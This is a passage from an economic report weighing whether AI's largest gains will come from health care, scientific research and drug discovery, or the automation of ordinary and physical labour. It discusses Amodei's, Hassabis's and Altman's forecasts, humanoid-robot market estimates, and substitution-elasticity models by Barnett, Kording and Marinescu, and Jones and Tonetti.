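The slowdown may also be ending. Spending growth picked up in 2023 and 2024 and stayed faster in 2025. CMS now projects that health spending will rise by 2.6 percentage points of GDP between 2024 and 2034. Conversable Economist's *Bending the Curve of Health Care Costs at Last* (2026) notes that a rise of about this size each decade would match the pace from 1960 to 2010. But the same office's 2010 forecast proved far too high, so the projection is weak evidence that health care will keep getting more expensive at the old rate.

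*What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond* (Patel and Singhal, 2026) cites government data in which productivity in health care delivery fell by about 1% a year from 2019 to 2025, while it rose by 2% a year in the wider private economy. But such figures mostly measure the number of treatments rather than their results, so they don't reflect progress such as the fall in deaths after heart attacks.

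Ackley, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector*, measured output by the health that patients gain. They concluded that official statistics understate medical productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, with a range from 0 to more than 5. The lead researchers work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP. Adding 1.5 points to the fall of 1% would give growth of about 0.5% a year, still well behind the private economy, though this is only a rough sum because the two figures do not measure the same thing. The range matters more than the central figure, because health care productivity would still not grow at the low end but would outpace the rest of the economy at the high end.

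An earlier study, *Are medical care prices still declining*, estimated 2.8% a year for hospitals, but only by assuming that three conditions among Medicare patients were typical of all hospital care. Spending data are less encouraging. Patel and Singhal point out that US health spending per person rose about 3.5 times between 2000 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, while healthy life expectancy rose by only eight months. That comparison understates medicine's contribution, since drug overdoses and obesity also shorten lives. Ackley and colleagues suggest that the gains may be larger in other rich countries, where life expectancy has risen more and spending has grown more slowly.

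If medicine has been improving faster than the official figures show, health care has less lost ground to make up than supporters of this view assume, but it has also shown that it can absorb new technology. The improvement has been uneven. Cutler and Klarnet find that long-term care, such as nursing homes and help at home, makes up 11% of health spending but only 6% of the slowdown, while retail prescription drugs make up 9% of spending and 26% of the slowdown.

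## The view that scientific research, above all drug discovery, will gain most

Drugs have played a disproportionately large part in holding down US health spending. People who expect research to gain most think its benefits reach far beyond medicine. Researchers have to discover a new drug or a better battery material only once, and people everywhere can then use it for decades. The best-known supporters of this view run AI companies, so they have a commercial reason to promote it, but the economic argument for it does not depend on them.

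### What Amodei, Hassabis and Altman expect

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to work in biology and has made the case at the greatest length. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that "powerful AI" could deliver the next 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5–10 years of being built. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment and people through a computer. It would run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

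The prediction starts from Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once. Ten times the usual rate for 5–10 years would produce the predicted 50–100 years of progress. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, and he doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because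 experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei was bolder in a November 2026 video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* He had given a similar date in 2024, when he wrote that success in 7–12 years would fit an early arrival of powerful AI, which means between 2031 and 2036. But he left the condition about powerful AI out of that sentence in the video. Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to investors, where they wrote of "potentially curing" such diseases. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year timeline impossible.

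Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He wants to use AI to end all disease, according to WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026), and has also spoken of AI that could "solve energy". His drug company, Isomorphic Labs (2026), raised $5 billion in November. In the announcement, he spoke of "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials", so the company has yet to test a drug in people.

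Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes the broadest claim. In *Three Observations* (2025), he expects artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, to change some industries very little but make science much faster, an effect that "may surpass everything else". In December 2026 he said one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*. His hopes for the next few years are much smaller. EconoTimes reported that in October he hoped AI would find a candidate treatment for one major disease within a couple of years, which would still need testing.

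### Why most of the benefit goes to other people

When a baker finds a way to get more bread from the same oven, every other bakery that learns the method can use it at almost no extra cost. If 10,000 bakeries each save $5,000 a year, the method is worth $50 million a year, but the inventor's own shop saves only $5,000. Economists call the savings at the other bakeries a spillover. A patent lets the inventor charge those bakeries until it expires, but they usually still keep part of the savings.

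Because of spillovers, companies pay the whole cost of their research but receive only part of the benefit, so they will do less of it than would be best for everyone. Spillovers also make the income of drug companies, or of firms that sell AI to them, a poor measure of a discovery's worth when comparing sectors. A drug developed in Boston can treat patients in Lagos, and once the patent has expired, it may cost them very little.

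Epoch AI rejects this view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, partly because research explains only a small part of past growth. But it agrees that most of the contribution of research to productivity goes to people outside the company that does it, and some of its figures support this. Privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth from 1988 to 2022. Publicly funded research added about the same, by one estimate, with only a quarter of the total spending. The two estimates come from different methods, but they suggest that each public dollar added roughly three times as much as a private one, as you would expect if published results spread further than company secrets.

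Spillovers also do not grow in proportion to research. If five companies use similar AI models and find the same drug, the world gains one drug but pays for five searches. Ten times as much research could produce much less than ten times the benefit, unless AI can also spread the work over more problems.

### What longer life is worth

GDP would miss much of the benefit of a cure, because it leaves out the value of extra years of life. If a cure lets retired patients live five years longer, GDP per person could fall, because there would be more people but no more workers. Amodei instead expects the finances of US pensions and public health insurance to improve greatly, but that depends on treatments that keep older people healthy enough to work.

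To measure what GDP leaves out, Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimated how much Americans would be willing to pay for longer lives. They valued a permanent 1% fall in cancer deaths at nearly $500 billion and a cure for cancer at about $50 trillion. Both figures are lump sums that cover the benefits to current and future generations. A 1% fall in deaths from heart disease would be worth about the same as for cancer, according to NBER's summary of their work, *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2005). They valued the rise in US life expectancy over the twentieth century, about 30 years, at over $1.2 million for each person alive in 2000.

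Such values usually start from choices about small risks. If 10,000 workers each take an extra $500 a year for a job that will kill one more of them, together they accept $5 million for one death. Murphy and Topel then value each year of life by adding up a person's income, the value of their free time, and the enjoyment they get from spending beyond what it costs them. In one of their examples, a year is worth more than $180,000 to a man earning $45,000.

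Economists dispute these figures because workers may misjudge risks and the total depends heavily on how much weight future years get. The values also rise with income, so an extra year counts for more in a rich country than in a poor one. Some gains in longevity also cost more than they are worth. Murphy and Topel found that the extra years Americans had gained since 1970 were worth far more than the extra spending on medical care, but that for elderly women the costs were higher than the value.

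A lump sum is hard to compare with the yearly savings that AI might bring elsewhere. At an interest rate of 3%, $500 billion is equivalent to about $15 billion a year, and the $50 trillion for a cure to about $1.5 trillion a year, or roughly 15% of US GDP in 2000. After adjusting for inflation, a fall of about 10–15% in cancer deaths would be worth as much as the $200–360 billion a year that Sahni and colleagues think AI could save in US health care. But people could spend those savings on something else, while the value of longer life is an estimate of what they would give up to have it.

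Progress against one disease also makes progress against others more valuable, because someone saved from heart disease has more years to lose to cancer. Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in death rates since 1970 raised the value of further progress by about 18%. This strengthens the case for research across many diseases at once, which is what Amodei and Hassabis have in mind.

### Whether ideas are what research lacks

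This view assumes that AI can speed up research as a whole, but more ideas help only if a shortage of ideas is what holds research back. Amodei compares the problem to an air force that gains little from more pilots when it has run out of planes. He accepts that experiments, poor data and the complexity of living things will limit AI at first, but he expects it to find ways around them, for example by designing better experiments.

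In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had found a set of enzymes resembling CRISPR. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers had about 950 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, search a huge DNA database. It also reports that the agents did most of the work by themselves. The company's scientists do not know what the enzymes do, and *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes a dispute over the announcement. The search is evidence that AI can find promising leads with little human labor. But for CRISPR, the slow part was the 25 years between noticing it and using it, and it is not yet clear whether AI can shorten that period for the new enzymes.

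Much of a researcher's job also requires more than thinking. Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks that the US government's job database lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. This count slightly understates what AI could do on Amodei's account, because one of the tasks that failed the test is planning and directing studies, which he expects AI to do by giving instructions to people and robots. Preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials would still require physical work.

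Human trials are the hardest step to speed up. A new drug typically spends seven years in them, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. At that pace, a drug would have to start trials by late 2029 to reach patients within the decade that Amodei named. AI would have to find successful treatments for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness in about three years. By comparison, Altman hopes for one drug candidate against one disease in two years.

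Amodei replies that trials are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work. The statistics support this, at least for trial size. Suppose half the patients with some cancer die within two years. To show reliably that a drug cuts this to 45%, a trial needs about 1,560 patients per group. If the drug cuts it to 25%, about 55 per group are enough.

Small trials are quicker to fill and cheaper to run, but they would probably miss a side effect that harms one patient in a thousand, and measuring survival still takes time. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and thinks a drug could get through the whole process in about a year. But people who catch COVID-19 fall ill within days, so a vaccine trial can produce an answer in months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's might take years, unless researchers find an early sign of the disease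 that reliably predicts who will develop it.

Even if trials take as long as before, AI could still increase the number of new drugs by supplying candidates for many more trials at once. That would require more patients, doctors and money, and regulators would have more applications to read. Altman says computing power, trials, manufacturing and approval limit how fast discoveries reach patients. Drug companies expect slower change. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, wants to double the number of promising drugs that the company can successfully test in late-stage trials. He told MIT Technology Review that AI is already helping, though gradually.

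The AI companies' spending suggests that they expect laboratory work and clinical trials to slow them down. Anthropic wants to make research and development in the life sciences ten times faster and is building its own laboratories, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* (2026). Isomorphic Labs plans to put part of its $5 billion into the facilities and staff it needs to run trials.

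## The view that the largest gain is in automating ordinary labour

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think AI will be worth most in ordinary work, by which they mean all paid work outside research, whether at a desk or on a building site. They made the case in a 2025 Epoch AI essay that disputes the hopes of Amodei, Hassabis and Altman. Even a drug trial needs nurses, couriers and laboratory technicians as well as scientists, and most people's jobs are more like those three than like a researcher's.

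Proponents of this view argue that automating whatever costs the most today would create the most value. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

An input's elasticity of output is the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. For labour it is about 0.6, so AI that did the work of 10% more workers would raise output by about 6%. Erdil and Barnett estimate that the elasticity for research is roughly a fifth as large, so 10% more research would add a little over 1%. They expect a larger economy to invest more and learn more from experience, which could eventually make growth ten times faster than today.

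The same numbers also give a reason to automate research. Research has a fifth of the effect of ordinary labour for about a twentieth of the money, so an extra dollar spent on research adds roughly four times as much to output. The first AI systems that could do either job would therefore help society more in research, until the returns there fell. Erdil and Barnett reply that companies will mostly use AI elsewhere, because most of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company. Ordinary labour can also absorb far more AI before the returns fall.

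Pay may also be a poor guide to what companies will automate. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argues that some work may not be important enough to automate, as Fortune (2026) reports. Erdil has a commercial interest in the question because he co-founded Mechanize, which sells AI labs simulated workplaces for training their models and hopes to make it possible to automate all valuable work.

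### How much growth comes from research

US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about half of that growth to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per worker. Private and public research together account for about 0.4 percentage points, or a fifth. Much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. Investment is also weighted towards capital, which receives about $5 trillion a year, compared with $1 trillion for private research.

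Research's share of growth is probably more than a fifth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development*, the official figure for private research covers only the spillovers to other firms. The direct return to the companies that pay for the research is counted under capital instead, and is about 0.13 points a year in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* data. For public research, Erdil and Barnett relied on Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), who have since lowered their estimate from a quarter of total factor productivity growth to a fifth, which is still about 0.2 points. In total, research accounts for roughly 0.5 of the 2.0 points of yearly growth in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), or a quarter.

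Growth accounting may also miss a larger effect of research. When a factory buys a better machine, the accounts attribute most of the gain to capital, although somebody had to design the machine. Without new designs, companies would eventually run out of equipment worth buying, so some of the half attributed to capital also depends on research.

Erdil and Barnett answer that research would matter less than labour even if it caused all growth in total factor productivity, because its output elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour. But on that assumption, an extra dollar of research would add about ten times as much to output as an extra dollar of ordinary labour. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find returns of 140–210% on public research outside defence. Erdil and Barnett therefore have a good case that automating ordinary labour would bring the larger total gain, but a weaker one that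 it is the best use of scarce AI.

### Which jobs AI takes over first

Research could still come first if AI were able to automate it long before other work. Erdil and Barnett doubt that it can, and their main example is the medical scientist. These are the six of the job's 14 tasks in the O*NET database that they think need only abstract reasoning:

- standardising drug doses
- teaching
- writing journal articles
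- writing grant applications
- advising doctors and other researchers
- conferring with health officials and companies about safety standards

The other eight include using electron microscopes and evaluating the effects of drugs and pesticides. Erdil and Barnett also used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations, and found that much of the work requires physical presence or complex computer use.

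They conclude that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs. Several disruptive waves of automation would come before science sped up dramatically. In 2025 Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI able to do everything a remote worker does might arrive around 2045.

But automating a whole job is a demanding standard, and AI can be useful without meeting it. A scientist who hands over grant applications and data analysis has more time for experiments, even if no machine can run the microscope. O*NET is also imprecise for this purpose. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that O*NET's task descriptions are too broad to track the automation of AI research.

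Mathematics has since developed in the opposite order, with AI making original discoveries well before it had taken over most ordinary office jobs. In 2026 an AI model produced what Quanta Magazine calls the first historically significant proof to come from AI. Mathematicians improved on the proof within weeks and used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model. But Erdil and Barnett's reasoning implies that progress should be fastest in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory, so these results are weak evidence about medical science.

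AI research falls somewhere in between, since it happens on computers but depends on experiments. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI has already automated a major component of it. He cites measurements by the research group METR of the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The time a skilled person would need for these tasks grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

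AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that completing longer tasks is not the same as doing open-ended research. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The researchers concluded that the agents could do all the engineering without help but could not yet do the open-ended part. If AI does half of a project a hundred times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

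The prediction that AI would spread widely through ordinary work has held up better. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It finds that AI improves steadily across many tasks at once and rarely makes sudden leaps in a few. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, described in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

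It is harder to tell whether AI is displacing many workers. Hiring has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, but SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, points to other possible causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two studies find that hiring began to fall after the rate increases started.

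### Is physical labour the largest prize?

Some people go further than Erdil and Barnett and say that automating physical labour would bring the largest gain. The best-known estimates come from analysts at investment banks, such as Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley, rather than from economists or robotics researchers. Companies that make robots, or the chips inside them, have a financial interest in this view.

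Economics offers some support for this view. In Kording and Marinescu's example, making dinner takes both a recipe and cooking. If AI makes recipes almost free but cooking takes as long as before, any further gain has to come from the cooking.

Whether automating physical labour offers the largest gain depends on what counts as physical. Dingel and Neiman's figures imply that jobs people can't do from home account for about 54% of US wages, slightly more than the jobs they can. But that includes surgeons and teachers. Manual occupations alone account for about 30%, so they offer a smaller potential gain than remote work, for which Barnett has made a separate estimate. Counting unpaid household work would raise the physical share, as would including poorer countries, where more people do manual work.

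Construction is a good example of work that is left to automate. *Where Has Construction Automation Been Successful?* (Potter, 2026) puts direct labour at close to 50% of the cost of building a new single-family home in the United States, against 6–8% for making a car. Halving labour costs would make a house about 25% cheaper to build, but a car only 3–4% cheaper. The earliest attempt at construction automation that Potter knows of was a plastering machine from 1853. The cost shares indicate how much automation could save, but not how far robots have progressed since then or how well they work outside factories.

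### How analysts forecast the humanoid market

Forecasts for humanoid robots reach trillions of dollars. Some measure the wages of workers robots might replace, and others measure future robot sales.

Morgan Stanley's *Could AI Robots Help Fill the Labor Gap?* projects 8 million working humanoids in the United States by 2040, affecting $357 billion in wages, and 63 million by 2050, affecting 40% of employees and roughly $3 trillion in payroll. Forty percent of today's 159 million payroll jobs is about 64 million, so the 2050 forecast amounts to roughly one robot per affected worker, with each robot affecting about $48,000 of pay a year. Robotics and Automation News (2025) described the same $3 trillion as Morgan Stanley's estimate of the US "total addressable market", the most that sellers could hope to earn.

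The investment bank William Blair also starts from jobs with physical tasks. It puts the US opportunity at $1.3–1.7 trillion in the near term and $3.8–5.4 trillion later. If wages are 60% of US output and manual workers get 30% of them, those workers earn roughly $5 trillion a year in total, which is about the high end of the forecast.

Maliarenko, writing for the business site Oninvest, describes an even simpler calculation that Jonas has made for the whole world. Multiplying about 4 billion workers by $10,000 each gives $40 trillion, about a third of the world's GDP. This measures how much work people do and does not estimate how much of it a robot could do.

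Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts humanoid robot sales of about $5 trillion by 2050. The bank expects over 1 billion humanoids by then, about 90% of them in industry and commerce and only 80 million in homes. It expects the price in high-income countries to fall from about $200,000 in 2024 to $50,000 in 2050. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* gives annual revenue of $4.7 trillion, or a little under $5,000 per robot, which is about the yearly cost of a $50,000 machine that lasts ten years.

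The forecast is therefore mostly a guess about how many robots people will buy. Morgan Stanley expects slow adoption until the mid-2030s, with 13 million in use worldwide in 2035, so almost all of the market depends on adoption in the following 15 years.

Neither method measures the gain to the economy. Counting wages leaves out the cost of the robots and assumes that they do the job as well as a person. Counting sales measures what buyers pay for the robots, which could be much less than the robots are worth to them, or more if the robots disappoint.

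### Cures, and AI that improves itself

Critics of Erdil and Barnett object that GDP leaves out the most valuable results of research. Murphy and Topel's estimate of the value of a cancer cure is equivalent to about 15% of US GDP every year. If the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 0.6, AI would have to add the equivalent of about a quarter more workers to raise output by as much.

Barnett replies that critics read the claim too broadly. He argues only that automating research alone would raise output by less than automating other labour, not that technological progress matters less than other benefits. He and Erdil add that new treatments also depend on equipment, buildings and factories, which general automation would make cheaper. This is a good answer to people who expect ideas alone to produce cures, but it doesn't settle which kind of automation is worth more to people,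 because output doesn't count the years of life that new treatments add.

Another objection is that AI companies may automate their own research first. AI researchers earn high salaries, few rules restrict their work, and the companies understand it better than any other. Automated researchers could then improve AI, which would make them better at research and speed up further improvements, long before robots or office software had spread through the economy.

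Erdil and Barnett accept that this loop would be about as likely as not to speed up by itself if AI research depended only on researchers' effort. But it also needs experiments, which require chips. The computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing 3–4-fold a year, which suggests that progress depends on computing power as well as effort. To illustrate the limit, Erdil and Barnett use US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If that number also applied to effort and chips, and each accounted for half the cost of research, the standard formula implies that even unlimited effort could speed up research only about fivefold. Going further would take more chips, and therefore factories, power plants and construction workers, so general automation would matter again.

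Nobody has a good estimate of this number for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett admit. If it were 1 or higher, the limit would disappear. More recent work has not settled the matter. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubles its author's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. Anson Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the debate rests on weak data and that experiments are the best way to get better data.

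## Whether work that AI cannot do limits the gain from work it can

Even if AI could do every task that needs only a computer and an internet connection, somebody would still have to drive ambulances, run classrooms and mend roofs. If extra computer work can substitute for those jobs, output can keep growing with the supply of AI, and knowledge-based services should gain most. If it can't, the work AI can't do will limit the gains from the work it can, and further progress will be worth most in health care, education and physical labour. The four views differ most on this point.

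Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, asks whether remote work, once automated, will shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, or grow, as British textiles did.

A sector's share can shrink even when the gain was large. Farming employed 80–90% of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs under 2% now, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), and real income per worker is about 25 times as high. Farm machinery let most of the workforce leave and make other things. But there is little left to gain from making crops cheaper. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm gate, while corn flakes and corn chips cost 20 to 40 times as much because people still have to truck, process, package and sell them. Free corn would cut their price by only 2.5–5%.

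### How large the gain could be

Barnett writes the output of the economy as a function of two inputs, remote work and all other work:

Y = A × [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of other work, and A is the general level of technology. The weight on remote work, α, is 0.34, the share of job tasks that Barnett found could be done remotely. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. The formula is called a constant elasticity of substitution production function because σ stays the same whatever the amounts of R and N.

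It is easiest to measure everything relative to today, so that A, R, N and Y all start at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

If AI doubles the amount of remote work, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.17 + 0.66), or 1.20 times its original level. With unlimited remote work, the first term falls to zero and output reaches 1 ÷ 0.66, or 1.52 times its original level. An economy with an infinite supply of software, legal advice and bookkeeping would be only 52% richer, because it would have the same number of nurses, cooks and builders.

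People who used to do remote work could become nurses, cooks and builders. Barnett assumes that about half of them would move to other work. If 34 of every 100 workers do remote work, 17 would join the 66 who do everything else, increasing their number by about 26%. The limit on output rises by the same proportion, to about 1.9. If all 34 moved, it would be about 2.3.

The same calculation at other elasticities gives these results, with output as a multiple of today's:

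| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times as much remote work, nobody moves | Unlimited remote work, nobody moves | Unlimited remote work, half the displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 42 | 53 |
| 1 | 4.8 | no limit | no limit |
| 4 | 26 | no limit | no limit |
| 10 | 31 | no limit | no limit |

The limit disappears at an elasticity of 1, but in practice the gain does not jump there. At 0.9, the economy could in theory grow 42-fold, yet a hundredfold increase in remote work gets it less than a tenth of the way. Near 1, the gain depends mainly on how much AI is available to do the work.

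Barnett used 0.5 and 10 as the ends of the range and assumed 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work as today, which would take tens of billions of AI workers running in data centres. US output would roughly double at the low end and grow more than tenfold at the high end. Over a decade, that is growth of more than 7% a year at the low end and more than 25% at the high end. Barnett thinks a tenfold expansion is probable and does not rule out a hundredfold one.

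The weight of 0.34 matters much less than the elasticity. It is a share of tasks, but the formula's weight should be a share of income. Jobs that people can do from home account for about 46% of US wages, and using 0.46 raises the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 from 1.5 to about 1.9. But Barnett's formula leaves out buildings and machines, which amounts to assuming they grow along with everything else. If they stay fixed, the relevant share is remote workers' pay as a share of all income, which is only about 28%, and the limit falls to about 1.4.

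### Barnett's evidence that the two kinds of work are substitutes

Barnett thinks an elasticity below 1 is unrealistic, mainly because of what happened in 2020. Roughly a third of American workers suddenly began working from home. Output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working altogether. Barnett argues that the economy should have done much worse if remote and in-person work were strong complements. Fitting the formula to US data gives an elasticity of 12.9, though Barnett warns against trusting the exact figure.

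In 2020, the pandemic moved existing office work such as accounting into people's homes and showed that much of it had never needed an office. Hospitals, warehouses and grocery stores stayed open with staff on site, so the pandemic did not test whether more accounting could make up for fewer nurses.

Barnett accepts that this reading is plausible but thinks it leads to the same conclusion, since AI could then take over a larger share of all work. That is only partly right. Kording and Marinescu cite an estimate that 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic. Putting 0.60 into the formula at an elasticity of 0.5 raises the limit from 1.5 to 2.5, a large gain but far less than tenfold.

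The other evidence comes from studies of how easily workers with more education replace workers with less. Barnett cites a review of 682 estimates from 72 studies. Most lie between 1 and 3, but after correcting for journals' tendency to publish low estimates, the true value is probably closer to 4. Education is a loose stand-in for whether work can be done remotely, because surgeons and teachers are highly educated and have to be in the room. Graduates can also take warehouse jobs, which a language model can't do, so these studies partly measure people switching tasks. The studies also cover modest changes in the mix of workers, while Barnett needs the estimate to hold when one input grows a hundredfold.

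Barnett sets a floor of 0.5, the value economists often use for substitution between food and everything else, reasoning that nothing is harder to replace than food. Other economists use values near or below this floor as their central case.

### Why more intelligence may add less and less

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, treat final output as a combination of "physical" and "intelligence" output. In their model, workers can move freely between producing the two. AI can replace them in intelligence tasks, and its supply grows far faster than that of buildings, machines or people. If physical and intelligence output are complements, each extra unit of intelligence adds less than the one before. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare this to a baseball batter who, even with an infinitely clever brain, would still miss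 balls that are out of reach.

Kording and Marinescu's classroom example is closer to the sectors this report covers. AI can write better lesson materials, but a teacher has to deliver them, keep order and run the hands-on activities, so better materials help only up to a point. The two also note that US school districts that taught online during the pandemic did significantly worse than others. The pandemic therefore supports both sides, because Barnett looks at GDP, which held up fairly well, while Kording and Marinescu look at what children learned. The lost learning would hardly show up in GDP, because statisticians value public schooling mostly by what it costs to provide.

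Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity at 0.6, which would limit the gain in Barnett's formula to about 1.9-fold if nobody moved. They say that nobody has measured it directly. They took the number from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. The analogy is weak because most factory-floor labour is physical by their own definition.

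They also find that automation could raise wages at first and lower them later. Suppose AI takes over a restaurant's marketing and food buying. The cooks and waiters can serve more customers, so their work is worth more. But as the people who used to do the marketing look for kitchen jobs, there are too few kitchens for them all. In the main simulation, the benefit to cooks and waiters is larger early on and the effect of crowding is larger later.

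The rise and fall in wages depends on numbers that Kording and Marinescu chose partly to produce it. The weight on the physical sector is 0.20 in their main simulation, and when they raise it to 0.35, wages rise throughout. If the stock of AI doubles every six months while automation proceeds, wages rise and then level off instead of falling. Doubling the stock of physical capital makes the peak higher. They call the pattern a possibility, not a prediction.

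More generally, the easier it is to replace in-person services with virtual ones, the more total output should grow, but the worse wages should do once AI has taken over most intelligence tasks. The country that gains most from remote AI could therefore also have the most trouble sharing the gain.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, are more pessimistic about substitution. They compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 and give a simple formula for the most that perfect automation of some tasks could add:

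largest possible output ÷ current output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks. The formula gives the same limit as Barnett's does when nobody changes jobs. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5, doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by only about 2%. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. Automating it perfectly would multiply output by 1.14 at an elasticity of 0.25, by 1.5 at 0.5 and by 3.4 at 0.75. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by a little under 20%.

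Even if machines did the work that makes up 95% of GDP, output would rise only about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti suggest that the remaining work might include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom. Health care and education involve a lot of this kind of work.

Jones and Tonetti chose such a low number partly because the many studies of how easily capital replaces labour almost always find a value below 1. One review argues for 0.3, and recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because they also include firms handing whole tasks over to machines.

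Computers are the more telling evidence because they are a case of intelligence getting much cheaper. The share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have grown as it got cheaper. But AI that can do a whole job might not need someone to instruct it, as computers have, so the past share of computers may understate how well AI will replace other work.

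Weak links slow growth in their model but do not always stop it. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, average income in 2060 is only 13% above the existing trend. If machines across the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and explodes around 2060, once machines can do the remaining tasks.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will reach those last tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert, and argues that growth will speed up only after automation removes the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises the argument as implying a modest effect for a decade or two, even though Jones expects AI to be the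 most transformative technology of the modern era. A critic who heard Jones speak notes in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that Jones's fastest scenario reaches growth of 13% a year by 2040. The critic expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30%.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to the assumption of weak links. But Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, describe a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks, provided automation spreads through tasks fast enough.

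### Which of the remaining work is essential

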